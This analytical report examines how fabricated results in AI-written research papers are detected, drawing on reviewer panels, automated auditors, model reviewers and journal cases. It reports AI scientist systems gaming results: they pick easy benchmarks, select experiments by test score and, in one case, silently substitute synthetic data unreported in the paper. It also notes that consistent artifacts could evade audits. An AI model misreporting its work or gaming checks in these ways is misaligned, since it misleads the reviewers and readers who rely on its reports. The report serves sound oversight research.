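### Were serious failures "reliably caught"?

*FARS* says the most serious failures, such as numbers with no source and methods that differ from the code, are "both present and reliably caught". Its evidence is that 20 of the 22 reviews that mentioned hallucinated methods, and 16 of the 21 that mentioned fabricated results, also carried a formal flag.

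These figures show that reviewers who noticed a serious problem usually reported it. The share of fabrications the panel noticed is unknown, because Analemma had no independent count of the fabrications in these papers. If the panel had overlooked another 200 fabricated results, the figures would still be 20 of 22 and 16 of 21.

The overlap between reviewers' flags offers a rough substitute. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some of the animals, then counting the marked ones in a second catch. If there are few, the population must be much larger than either catch. Here, a flag from one reviewer serves as the mark.

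If every flag was correct, all the faulty papers were equally easy to spot and reviewers worked independently, the chance that a second reviewer confirms a flag equals the chance that a single reviewer spots a faulty paper, which would be 25% to 38%. Since a sixth of the reviews contained a flag, between 44% and 66% of the papers would then have had an integrity problem, compared with the 27.9% that the panel flagged.

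None of these assumptions is quite true. Mistaken flags reduce the overlap and make reviewers look less perceptive than they were, while problems that everyone notices have the opposite effect. The estimate depends on eight papers at most and covers every kind of integrity problem, from invented references to invented results. It is too crude to use as a catch rate, but it makes it hard to accept that such problems are reliably caught.

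The study also can't show how much the code and logs helped, because no group reviewed the same papers without them. Analemma argues that the audit exposes problems that ordinary peer review can't. That is probably true of most numbers that contradict the logs and of methods that differ from the code. But the panel also found invented references, contradictions between tables and text, and faulty proofs, which a careful reader could find with only the manuscript and a literature search.

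The instructions required reviewers to check claims against the artifacts, but *FARS* does not report which files they opened or how long they spent on them. A review without a flag could have come from someone who traced every number or only glanced at the repository.

### Why FabScore found fewer problems

Chen and colleagues also ran FabScore on 30 FARS papers. It verified 97.9% of the 1,352 claims and found fabrications in three papers (10%). The human panel had flagged 27.9% of the papers it reviewed.

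Much of the gap probably comes from what each method counts. FabScore covers only numerical results and figures, so it excludes invented references, exaggerated novelty and most unfair comparisons. Between 8 and 16 papers, or 6% to 11% of those reviewed, had a flagged review that mentions fabricated results, and FabScore's 10% falls within that range. But FabScore also counts results from a procedure other than the one described, which the review form lists under hallucinated methods. Including flagged reviews that mention hallucinated methods changes the range to 9% to 26%. A narrower range isn't possible because the published totals don't show which reviews and papers overlap.

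"Cap-and-Spill" is an example of how a result can be misleading even if its numbers are real. The paper proposes a faster way to run a mixture-of-experts model, a neural network that sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of its many specialised parts, called experts. The standard method reserves space for 43 tokens per expert, enough for the worst case. The new method sends each expert up to 16 tokens in a first pass and any overflow in a second.

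In *How Is FARS, The Fully Automated Research System?*, Mao (2026) reports being unable to see from the paper where the speed-up could come from, because the second pass would need space for the other 27 tokens, bringing the total back to 43. Mao then asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to examine the published code. The model attributed the entire speed-up to three defects that slowed the standard method. It also found that the second pass had space for only 16 tokens, so the program would silently drop the rest.

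This diagnosis comes from a model that Mao had told what to look for, and rerunning the experiment with a repaired baseline would be stronger evidence. If the diagnosis is right, the reported times may match the logs exactly, and someone checking the numbers could pass them without noticing that the code drops tokens. A human reviewer could reasonably flag the unfair comparison. Mao first became suspicious when reading the manuscript, and the explanation then came from the code.

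The samples differ too. With only 30 papers, a 10% result is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 27%. Chen and colleagues do not explain how they chose the 30, and the panel's 140 were the ones that volunteers wanted to review. FabScore's agent misses some fabrications, as the comparison with a second agent showed, and nobody checked whether the human reviewers' flags were correct. Neither study compared its findings with the other's paper by paper, so it is unknown whether the panel flagged the three papers in which FabScore found fabrications.

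A stricter rule can make the rate much higher. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee and colleagues failed any paper that missed one integrity criterion. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that papers by Claude Opus 5.5 met 90.4% of the criteria on average, but only four of the 15 met them all. The benchmark's 84% overall failure rate is therefore weak evidence of whether its papers were less honest than those by FARS, especially as the systems and tasks also differed.

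### The gap between human and automated scores

Analemma also scored the papers with the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI reviewer at PaperReview.ai. Its scores averaged 5.00 out of 10 over 165 papers, while the human scores averaged 3.23 over 140 papers.

The model's scores also varied very little. In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) found that 75.7% of its scores for the first 103 FARS papers lay between 5.0 and 6.0. Only 1.8% of the papers in Analemma's larger set reached 6, the threshold for acceptance. The human panel gave lower scores on average, but more papers reached that threshold, with 16 of 140 (11.4%) averaging a 6. This is partly because 14 of those 16 had only one reviewer, so no second score could lower the average.

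The problems reviewers flagged in the logs explain little of why the human scores were lower than the model's. The average rating was about 2.0 in reviews with a flag and 3.4 in reviews without one. Without the flagged reviews, the human average would still be about 1.6 points below the model's.

The human and model scales may not match. Human reviewers could give only even numbers, so someone who thought a paper fell just short of acceptance had to give it a 4, while the model could give it a 5.5. The human reviewers objected mainly to the quality of the evidence, and 92.9% of their reviews criticised the experiments. Pal and Mueller found similar complaints in the automated reviews, which mentioned weak baselines, missing related work and thin statistics more often for papers that scored below 5.

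## Experiments comparing review of the paper alone with review of code and logs

Analemma's study had no comparison group without the code and logs. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for known faults in AI-written research, either from the paper alone or with the logs and code as well. In the December 2025 version of their study, the model's accuracy was 51.4% with the paper alone, about chance level, and 74.0% with the paper, logs and code.

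### Four pitfalls in two AI scientist systems

Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist-v2 produced the research. Both systems had to develop a program that decides whether a sequence of symbols follows a hidden rule. Each symbol is one of four shapes in one of four colours. Luo and colleagues invented this task to control the difficulty of the data, the number of wrong labels and the measures of success. They then tested the systems for four pitfalls.

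One pitfall is choosing datasets because they are easy. The team offered the AI systems 20 datasets at five levels of difficulty. When the AI Scientist-v2 could see the best known score on each dataset, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest level. Without those scores, 18.0% did, close to the 20% expected from random choice. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets and mostly chose the first ones on the list.

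Data leakage means a program learns from the test data, so its test score overstates how well it would do on new cases. The written study reports no clear case of this in either system's own work. Kasirzadeh (2025) says in a short talk about the project, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, that the systems did peek at test data, but the published results don't support that claim.

One run in the leakage test came closer to fabrication. Agent Laboratory replaced the supplied data with a synthetic dataset, and its logs recorded faster training or prototyping as the reason. The paper did not mention the switch. It reported an accuracy of 66%, below the 70% achievable on the real data, so the number would not have made a reader suspicious.

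To test for metric misuse, meaning the choice of a measure because it flatters the result, the team defined two equally reasonable measures. Shape-weighted accuracy is

Σ cᵢ · correctᵢ / Σ cᵢ

where cᵢ is the number of different shapes in sequence i, and correctᵢ is 1 if the program classified that sequence correctly and 0 otherwise. Colour-weighted accuracy is the same with colours. By flipping labels on some of the sequences with all four shapes, the team could make the shape measure come out lower than the colour measure, and vice versa.

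Which measures Agent Laboratory used depended mostly on their order in its instructions. When the shape measure came first, it used only that one in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the colour measure would have made its results look better. When the colour measure came first, it used both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist-v2 often reported both, but in many runs it used neither and used its own measures instead. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of intentional misuse.

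The last pitfall, post-hoc selection bias, is running many experiments and reporting the one with the best test score. The team took five experiments from each project, ranked from best to worst on all their scores, and then reversed only the test scores. A system that ignored test scores would have chosen the same experiment either way. After the reversal, the AI Scientist-v2 picked the experiment with the worst training and validation scores in 49% of trials, up from zero, and Agent Laboratory did so in 10%, up from 1%.

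### What the logs and code added

For the audit experiment, the team assembled and hand-labelled 200 cases for each pitfall from the two systems' projects, half with the pitfall and half without. Leakage and metric misuse were too rare in the systems' own work, so the team inserted them. For leakage, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, and edited the logs to match.

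The auditor was a May 2025 preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In both conditions it received the paper, the task description and a set of rules for spotting one pitfall. In the fuller condition it also received the execution logs and the code. It then answered yes or no and gave its reasons.

| Pitfall | Recall, paper only | False alarm rate, paper only | Recall, with logs and code | False alarm rate, with logs and code |
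|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark selection | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection bias | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Average | 47.0% | 44.3% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

Given only a project's paper, the auditor flagged flawed projects barely more often than sound ones. Adding the code and logs improved its accuracy on all four pitfalls. Luo and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻⁷ for all four improvements, but their counts support a value that small only for leakage. For benchmark selection, the auditor got 115 of 200 cases right from the paper alone and 145 with the code and logs as well, which gives a p-value of about 0.002. That improvement remains significant after correcting for four tests.

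The size of the improvement is harder to generalise. For leakage, the team describes changing the code and logs but not the manuscript. If the manuscripts were unchanged, no reader could have identified the altered projects from the paper alone, so a result near chance was inevitable. Real leakage usually raises the reported score, which might make a careful reader suspicious. The experiment may therefore understate how much a reader can learn about leakage from a paper. It is more informative about faults that can't be detected from the text, such as a realistic number reported for a run that never happened.

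The auditor always received the logs and code together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Luo and colleagues think logs matter most for post-hoc selection, because logs list all the runs, including those the paper leaves out. The results fit this, as recall doubled while false alarms hardly changed. Code matters most for leakage, because it shows which data the program trained on. Benchmark selection was the easiest pitfall to recognise from the paper alone, probably because a paper normally names its datasets. It also had the most false alarms even with full access, perhaps because judging whether a dataset is too easy is partly subjective.

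An apparent copying mistake may explain the weak result for post-hoc selection. In the study's appendix, the instructions for that pitfall end with a question about whether the paper involves data leakage. If the auditor received the same text, it may sometimes have checked for data leakage instead.

Even with full access, the auditor missed over a fifth of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. It also had an advantage over an ordinary reviewer because it was told which fault to look for. A venue would have to run all four checks to look for all four pitfalls. If the errors were independent, a project free of all four would have a 77% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.58 × 0.78 × 0.71 × 0.73). A newer model would probably do better, but the experiment used only one model.

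None of the four pitfalls is outright invention, because in each case a program can run and produce the number in the paper. Under a broad definition, leakage would count as fabrication if the paper said that the test data was kept separate, since the reported result would then come from a different procedure from the one described. Choosing easy datasets would not count even under that definition. The nearest thing to invention that Luo and colleagues found was made-up datasets, which were not among the four pitfalls in the audit experiment. Their experiment therefore does not directly estimate how many invented results an auditor would catch.

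Fabricated results may be easier to catch than these pitfalls once someone reads the code. A success rate typed into a script is visible in a single line, whereas detecting post-hoc selection requires comparing many runs. FabScore's high precision is consistent with this.

### Newer model reviewers that read the code

Miyai and colleagues call for reviewing agents that can examine all of a paper's code and result data along with the manuscript. Some AI reviewers now do part of this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The models included Gemini 3.0, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5, and several scientists praised them for checking the code. One wrote that Gemini 3.0 had found a computational bias in the code that "no other reviewer could have found from reading the manuscript alone".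 For another paper, Gemini 3.0 flagged that the program might not detect "hidden split reads", a pattern in genetic sequencing data, in the way the manuscript described. A third scientist credited it with catching an error involving a reference atlas that the human reviewers had missed.

These papers came from ordinary journals, so the discrepancies were more likely honest mistakes than fabrications. But an auditor would see much the same mismatch between a method and its description either way. Favourable comments also don't measure how often auditors catch such discrepancies. One scientist praised the discovery of a problem in the code but added that it mattered only "if true".

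### Integrity concerns and accepting scores

*BadScientist* measured how often model reviewers given only the manuscript raised integrity concerns about a paper but still recommended it. Its research team used GPT-5 to write six sets of papers with no real experiments behind them. Three other OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then reviewed them.

The team averaged the three overall scores and applied two acceptance thresholds. The stricter one, an average of 7, was meant to match ICLR 2025's acceptance rate of 31.7%. The looser one was 6.667, above which a real submission had at least a 50% chance of being accepted by human reviewers. Because the three reviewers gave whole-number scores, the thresholds differ by only one point in the total (21 against 20). Across the six sets, 32% to 67% of the fabricated papers passed the stricter threshold and 49% to 82% passed the looser one. The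 models therefore accepted papers without experiments at least as often as ICLR accepts real submissions.

The abstract of *BadScientist* on the website of ACL 2026, where the paper appeared, gives the highest acceptance rate as 18%, but the detailed results support 82%. Even the least successful set had an acceptance rate of 32%, so 18% can't be the maximum. Since 82 and 18 add up to 100, the abstract may mistakenly give the rejection rate.

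In each set, between 31% and 52% of the papers drew an integrity concern from at least one of the three models. Nearly all of these concerns came from o3, which still gave an accepting score in about a third of the reviews where it raised one. In three of the six sets, o4-mini gave an accepting score every time it raised a concern, but it did so so rarely that each of those results probably rests on two to five reviews. The o3 result is more reliable and nearly as worrying, because an organiser who looked only at the scores would have missed many of its warnings.

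Asking for an integrity check did not solve this. The team had the models review 50 of the fabricated papers and 50 real ICLR submissions, with a verdict on fabrication in each review. The share of papers that drew a concern from at least one model rose from 57% to 86%, but the share above the stricter acceptance threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. The team treats this as a paradox, but the published rates combine real and fabricated papers, so some of the extra acceptances may have been deserved.

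The team also tried dropping the review and asking only for a verdict.

| Model and task | Recall | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, review with integrity check | 81.6% | 44.9% | 67% |
| o3, verdict only | 98% | 84% | 57% |
| o4-mini, review with integrity check | 0% | 8% | 46% |
| o4-mini, verdict only | 64% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1, review with integrity check | 0% | 0% | 50% |
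| GPT-4.1, verdict only | 24% | 12% | 56% |

Only o3 did much better than random guessing, which would be right half the time. When o3 had no review to write, it flagged almost every paper as fabricated. GPT-4.1 flagged nothing during its reviews and little otherwise. o4-mini flagged real papers slightly more often than fabricated ones.

Even o3's 67% may overstate how well it detects fabrication. An AI system wrote all the fabricated papers, while people presumably wrote most of the ICLR submissions. A model could therefore get some verdicts right by recognising the style of AI writing, which would not help separate honest AI-written papers from fabricated ones. On the other hand, the experiment treats every ICLR submission as sound, and a few of the verdicts counted as false alarms may have been correct.

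These results agree with those from Agents4Science, where the model reviewers questioned 13.8% of the fabricated results that FabScore found. All three reviewer models in *BadScientist* date from early 2025, so their exact error rates are weak evidence about current models. However, even a better model can't tell from a consistent manuscript that an experiment was never run.

### How much a flag is worth

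Half of the papers in the *BadScientist* test set were fabricated. The share is probably lower at most venues, which makes each flag less reliable. Suppose a conference receives 100 papers, 20 of them fabricated, and uses the best detector in the table, o3 reviewing with an integrity check. The detector would flag about 16 of the 20 fabricated papers (81.6%) and about 36 of the 80 sound ones (44.9%). Only 31% of the 52 flagged papers would be fabricated.

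The detector would be more useful for clearing papers than for identifying fabricated ones. A flag would raise the probability of fabrication from 20% to 31%, while the absence of one would lower it to 8%, or about four of the 48 unflagged papers.

The same calculation works for any detector and any level of fabrication. The table also includes the auditor from Luo and colleagues' experiment, but its error rates are for the four pitfalls, not fabrication.

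| Detector | Flags correct if 1 in 20 papers is faulty | If 1 in 5 is | If 3 in 4 are |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, review with integrity check | 9% | 31% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1, verdict only | 10% | 33% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, paper only | 5% | 21% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with logs and code | 12% | 39% | 89% |

The last column is close to the rough estimate for all Agents4Science submissions under FabScore's broad definition of fabrication. Even a poor detector is usually right when it flags a paper at such a venue, because most papers there are faulty, but it would mostly flag honest authors at an ordinary conference.

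GPT-4.1's flags are about as reliable as o3's, even though it finds only a quarter of the fabricated papers. A flag's reliability depends on the ratio of recall to the false alarm rate, which is 2.0 for GPT-4.1 and 1.8 for o3. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash the logs and code raised its ratio from about 1.1 to 2.6, but most of its flags would still be wrong if one paper in five were faulty.

At that rate, the ratio would have to be 36 for nine out of ten flags to be correct. An auditor with a recall of 78.3% could wrongly flag no more than about 2% of sound papers. A single yes-or-no verdict from one of these models falls far short of that standard. A flag that cites a specific line of code or log entry is much more useful because a person can check it in minutes.

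### Fabrications that match their own records

Comparing a paper with its code and logs can reveal contradictions, but it can't expose an invented result that appears consistently in all of them. Luo and colleagues acknowledge a version of this limit, warning that their method may not work for deliberate misuse or for misuse that never appears in the logs. In their experiment, the auditor had to recognise leakage from the code alone, because the team had edited the logs to match the code.

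This matters less for the fabrications in most of the AI-written papers described so far, because nobody seems to have tried to hide them, and audits catch such carelessness well. If venues required artifacts, authors who wanted to deceive would have a reason to make them consistent, so today's audits may not predict how well a requirement would work once people adapted to it.

Rerunning the code is a stronger check because it shows whether the program produces the reported number, but not whether the data is genuine. To check the data, an auditor needs evidence from outside the submission, such as the original source of a public dataset or a record kept by someone other than the author. *BadScientist* recommends verifying a paper's provenance, among other safeguards.

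### Whether venues should require logs and code

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with every AI-generated manuscript, and that developers of AI scientist systems release these files. Their experiment supports the general idea, because their auditor could do almost nothing without the logs and code.

Requiring code and logs should add little work for authors in computational fields. An AI scientist system already writes its own code and can log each run automatically, so the author only has to keep and upload the files. The requirement would be harder to meet for research that uses confidential data or physical experiments. In a laboratory study, a log can record what the software did but not whether anyone mixed the chemicals. Conferences that hide authors' names would also have to remove identifying details from the logs.

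Most of the work would fall to the people who check the files. ACL 2025 received more than 8,300 submissions. If a fifth of them had a particular pitfall, an auditor as accurate as the one in Luo and colleagues' experiment would flag about 3,300 papers, and about 2,000 of those flags would be wrong. On the same assumptions, checking only the 1,700 papers that the conference meant to accept would produce roughly 670 flags, about 410 of them wrong. That is still a lot of work, but it would be spent on the papers that readers will rely on.

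*BadScientist* raises the same concern about unpaid work for reviewers, and adds that false alarms can damage reputations and may disproportionately affect people whose writing differs from the norm, including non-native English speakers and neurodivergent researchers. This risk of bias is a strong argument against detectors that judge the manuscript. It applies less to checks of the artifacts, because whether a table matches the results file doesn't depend on how the author writes. Reviewers with access to code can still raise false alarms, as Claude Code did when it audited the *BadScientist* submission and mistook real models for invented ones.

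*BadScientist* recommends treating a flag as a reason to look more closely, not as an accusation. A person should examine every flagged paper, and its authors should be able to explain or appeal. It also recommends that no flagged paper be accepted unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag. That would stop reviewers from raising a concern and accepting the paper anyway, but it would work badly with a detector like o3, which flagged 44.9% of the real papers. Senior reviewers who had to override hundreds of mistaken flags would soon do it by habit. The rule makes more sense for flags that point to a specific contradiction in the artifacts.

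Another weakness of a requirement limited to AI-generated papers is that it depends on authors admitting that an AI system did the work, when they could avoid extra scrutiny by not saying so. Applying the rule to every computational paper would remove that incentive, but it would create more work for everyone else.

Venues would also have to make sure that the logs were complete, which a file upload alone can't prove. Reviewers can see post-hoc selection only if the logs include the discarded runs, and an author can submit a genuine log of just the one run that went well. The FARS reviews suggest that venues should also specify which results someone must trace back to the logs, starting with the main table and the ablations.

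## Undisclosed AI writing at ordinary conferences and journals

Agents4Science is one of the few venues that have knowingly reviewed AI-written papers. At ordinary conferences and journals, reviewers usually don't know whether an AI system wrote a paper, and hardly anyone compares the paper's results with its code. The evidence from these venues is therefore indirect, and comes mostly from invented references, which outsiders can check, and from an editor who interviewed authors about their papers.

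### How little authors disclose

Most journals have rules on AI use, but authors rarely disclose it. He and Bu (2025) found in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* that 70% of 5,114 journals had an AI policy, usually one requiring disclosure. They searched the full text of 75,000 papers from 2023 onwards, and only 76 (about 0.1%) disclosed AI use. According to *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026), the disclosure rate rose from about 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% later.

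*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) examined four computing conferences that required authors to acknowledge AI use. None of the papers acknowledged using AI for references. One acknowledged using it only for grammar, but contained a web address with a tag that ChatGPT adds to its links.

Text detectors fill part of this gap. NeurIPS ran a detector called Pangram on 969 submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view. It found signs of AI writing throughout 273 of them (28.2%), compared with about 1% of the papers accepted at ICLR 2026. But a detector assesses only the prose, so it can flag a paper whose researcher ran a real experiment and had a model write it up. Detectors also make mistakes. In *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, Reiter (2026), an editor-in-chief of the journal TACL, calls it bad practice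 to reject a paper based on a detector's result alone.

### A hundred invented references at NeurIPS 2025

GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI writing, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. Its software searches the web and academic databases for each reference, and an employee checks the ones it can't find. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 invented references. The company says 53 papers were affected, or 1.1% of those scanned, but the list names only 51. Three to five reviewers had read each paper.

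Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 references by their most obvious fault.

| Main fault | References | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Everything invented | 66 | A journal article by "John Smith and Jane Doe" |
| Real and false details mixed | 27 | A real paper with the wrong conference and some wrong authors |
| Identifier of an unrelated paper | 4 | A working link that leads to a different title and authors |
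| Unfilled template | 2 | A paper by "Firstname Lastname and Others" |
| Plausible but non-existent title | 1 | An article credited to a researcher who wrote similar ones |

Ansari reports that every reference had at least two kinds of fault, and argues that this combination explains why reviewers missed them. But the coding procedure gave each reference a second label, which guaranteed the 100% figure. A simpler explanation is that few reviewers read the bibliographies closely. Six of the references contained visible placeholders, such as "AnotherAuthor Zhang" or an identifier ending in "XXXX", which reviewers could have questioned without checking a database.

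Most of these papers were probably not AI-authored submissions. GPTZero lists two as likely AI-generated and another 20 as a likely mix of human and AI text. Some of the references were also meant to cite real sources. One paper's authors told GPTZero which article they had meant to cite, and it had the same first author as the invented one. *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a NeurIPS board statement suggesting that authors may have given a model a partial description of a source and asked it to format the reference.

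### Checks at ICLR and other conferences

ICLR checked its 2026 submissions itself and found invented references in many of them, according to its retrospective (ICLR, 2026). A program compared the references with databases and the web. It raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people examined each flagged paper. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed case and let the authors appeal. The retrospective doesn't give a separate count of these rejections, but ICLR rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions for violations of any kind, so at most 4% were rejected for invented references.

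The rate was much higher in the detection company's sample. GPTZero confirmed invented references in 50 of the 300 submissions it scanned, some of which had average review scores of 8 out of 10. At that rate, about 3,250 submissions would have contained one, over four times the number that ICLR rejected for all violations. Authors withdrew another 5,042 papers, which may explain part of the gap. GPTZero predicted only hundreds of cases overall, so it may not have considered its 300 papers typical.

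Invented references seem to be a recent problem. Bienz and colleagues found none in the 2021 proceedings of the four conferences they studied, but 13 of the 353 papers from 2025 cited titles that the researchers could not find. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe found almost 300 affected papers at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports three invented references in one conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 a year later.

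Reviewers catch some fabricated references. ACL reports that reviewers for its 2026 conference identified many non-existent references, and that the organisers rejected those submissions. A later automated check, confirmed by people, found more in over 100 papers that the conference had already accepted, and ACL rejected these as well. The share that reviewers caught is unknown because there is no count of the earlier cases. Studies of published papers can't measure this share either, because they include only the references that reviewers missed.

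### What missed references imply about results

Reviewers may miss invented references, which anyone can check in about a minute, because they don't regard checking references as their job. So even when several experts miss them, that may not show that they would also miss an invented result. NeurIPS told its 2025 reviewers to flag hallucinations, but a reviewer could follow that instruction by reporting only what they happened to notice.

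Checking a whole bibliography also takes much longer than a minute. Suppose a paper has 50 references and one is invented. A reviewer who checks five at random has a 10% chance of finding it, and three reviewers doing this independently have a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³). Checking all 50 would take each reviewer most of an hour, to find a fault that may not affect the paper's conclusions.

Reviewers have more reason to examine the results than the references, because the results largely determine whether a paper deserves acceptance. The missed references are therefore weak evidence about how carefully reviewers read a results table, but better evidence that they take details on trust when nothing looks wrong. A program can make up for this by checking references against public databases, but an experiment's numbers usually exist only in the authors' files.

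ICLR's rules, as it described them during the review period, forbid fabricating data, misrepresenting results and inventing references. But according to the retrospective, the organisers enforced the rules largely by looking for AI-written reviews and non-existent references.

It is also unclear whether papers with invented references are more likely to have invented results. The NeurIPS board said that such references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. The blog post *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) attacks this response as complacent, and Bienz and colleagues warn that readers can't tell what else the authors failed to verify. GPTZero's analysis can't settle the question because, as The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* points out, it covers only citations. Data from Agents4Science would allow a direct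 test, because its organisers checked the references and Chen and colleagues compared the results of 54 papers with the papers' code.

### Asking authors about their own papers

In August 2026, Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University tried questioning authors directly. Shah is an editor-in-chief of the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) and a co-author of the experiment on four pitfalls in AI scientist systems. "Asking Authors About Their Own Papers", Shah's post on TMLR's blog, describes the trial. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 summarises the post in *AI代写论文露馅* (2026).

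Shah informally picked ten papers that the journal was about to desk-reject (reject without sending to reviewers) and asked their authors for a conversation. One author withdrew the paper, one was too busy and one missed the appointment. In the seven conversations that took place, Shah asked first about basics, such as the notation and the main claims, and then about technical details.

| Outcome of the interview | Papers |
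|---|---|
| Answered everything | 1 |
| Explained the main ideas but struggled with details | 3 |
| Could not answer basic questions | 3 |

Each of the three papers in the last row had a single author. Two of these authors seemed to understand almost nothing in their papers, and the third could not find support in the text for several key results claimed in the abstract. Two authors who had failed the basic questions later sent written answers, which Pangram classified as entirely AI-generated.

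The author who answered everything had also made a major error in one of the paper's main conclusions. Shah found it while reading the paper, and the author acknowledged it. TMLR rejected all ten papers but allowed this author to submit a corrected version.

An interview can show whether an author understands the work, which is hard to judge from a manuscript now that language models can write fluent technical prose. It can also reveal decisions the manuscript omits. One author, explaining the analysis, unwittingly described p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until the result becomes statistically significant). A reader who saw only the final result would have been unlikely to notice it.

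But an interview can't establish whether the numbers are real. An author who knows a paper thoroughly may have invented its data, and one who understands very little of it may be submitting genuine results from an AI system. The interview also failed to catch the major error, since that paper's author had passed.

Shah chose only papers that the editors already considered poor, so the failure rate of three in seven does not apply to TMLR's submissions in general. It is even weaker evidence about papers that pass review, because none of the chosen papers had reached a reviewer. TMLR now desk-rejects about 53% of submissions, up from around 6% in 2023, and one aim of the trial was to check whether those decisions were sound. Shah did not interview authors whose papers were stronger, and some of them might also have struggled with technical details.

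The interviews would be hard to repeat on a large scale, since Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on eight papers. Shah and three colleagues have since tested greCAPTCHA, a program that writes questions about a paper for its author to answer under supervision. Thirty-one researchers took the test on their own paper and on an unfamiliar one. A randomly chosen score from the own-paper tests would be higher than one from the unfamiliar-paper tests about 90% of the time. About one genuine author in five could still fail. Some participants said co-authors had done the parts they could not explain.

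### Cases from ordinary journals and workshops

To confirm that an AI-written paper with invented results passed ordinary review, someone has to show both that an AI system did most of the work and that the results are invented. Several recent cases come close but lack proof of one or both.

In April 2026, the psychology journal *Technology, Mind, and Behavior* published a survey of 1,923 adults about AI and confidence at work. Sandra Grinschgl, a researcher at the University of Bern, noticed that the bars in one chart did not match their labels, according to Retraction Watch. On PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers, Grinschgl and two colleagues also raised concerns about inconsistent results, faulty references and a lack of ethics approval. The journal retracted the paper after its only author refused to share the data with the editors. The refusal is suspicious, but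 it does not prove that anyone invented the data or that an AI system wrote the paper.

Another journal published a paper on autism with a figure that contained a distorted bicycle and the label "Factor Fexcectorn". nobreakthroughs' *Riding the Autism Bicycle to Retraction Town* calls the figure obviously AI-generated and reports that readers on PubPeer also had concerns about the data. *Medical Frymbial*, a note from Emory University, adds that the text was formatted like a chatbot's answer and that many references did not support the claims. Reviewers passed the figure, which suggests very careless review, but a fake illustration does not show that the paper's numerical results are fake.

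The *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper by a high school student for citing non-existent references. The journal's investigation established that the author had used AI to find and interpret sources, but the paper was an argument about biased algorithms and did not depend on experimental results.

The closest case to large-scale AI writing involves a master's student at Oxford. Sukhareva's *How One Oxford Student Used AI to Commit Academic Misconduct* reports that workshops accepted several of the student's papers and that the student later admitted drafting papers with AI. The problem became public after a workshop organiser complained online and a materials scientist found a preprint that listed him as a co-author without his knowledge. Sukhareva also reports that some of the student's submissions referred to benchmarks that do not exist. Any scores on such benchmarks would have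 to be invented, but Sukhareva does not identify a specific example.

Readers exposed most of these problems through clues visible without the data or code, so careless papers are more likely to be discovered. A paper with real references, sensible figures and consistent invented numbers would give nobody an obvious reason to ask for the data, so publicly known cases are a poor guide to how many such papers exist. Journals can also retract a paper for missing data or fake references without deciding whether its results are genuine, so some cases are never confirmed.
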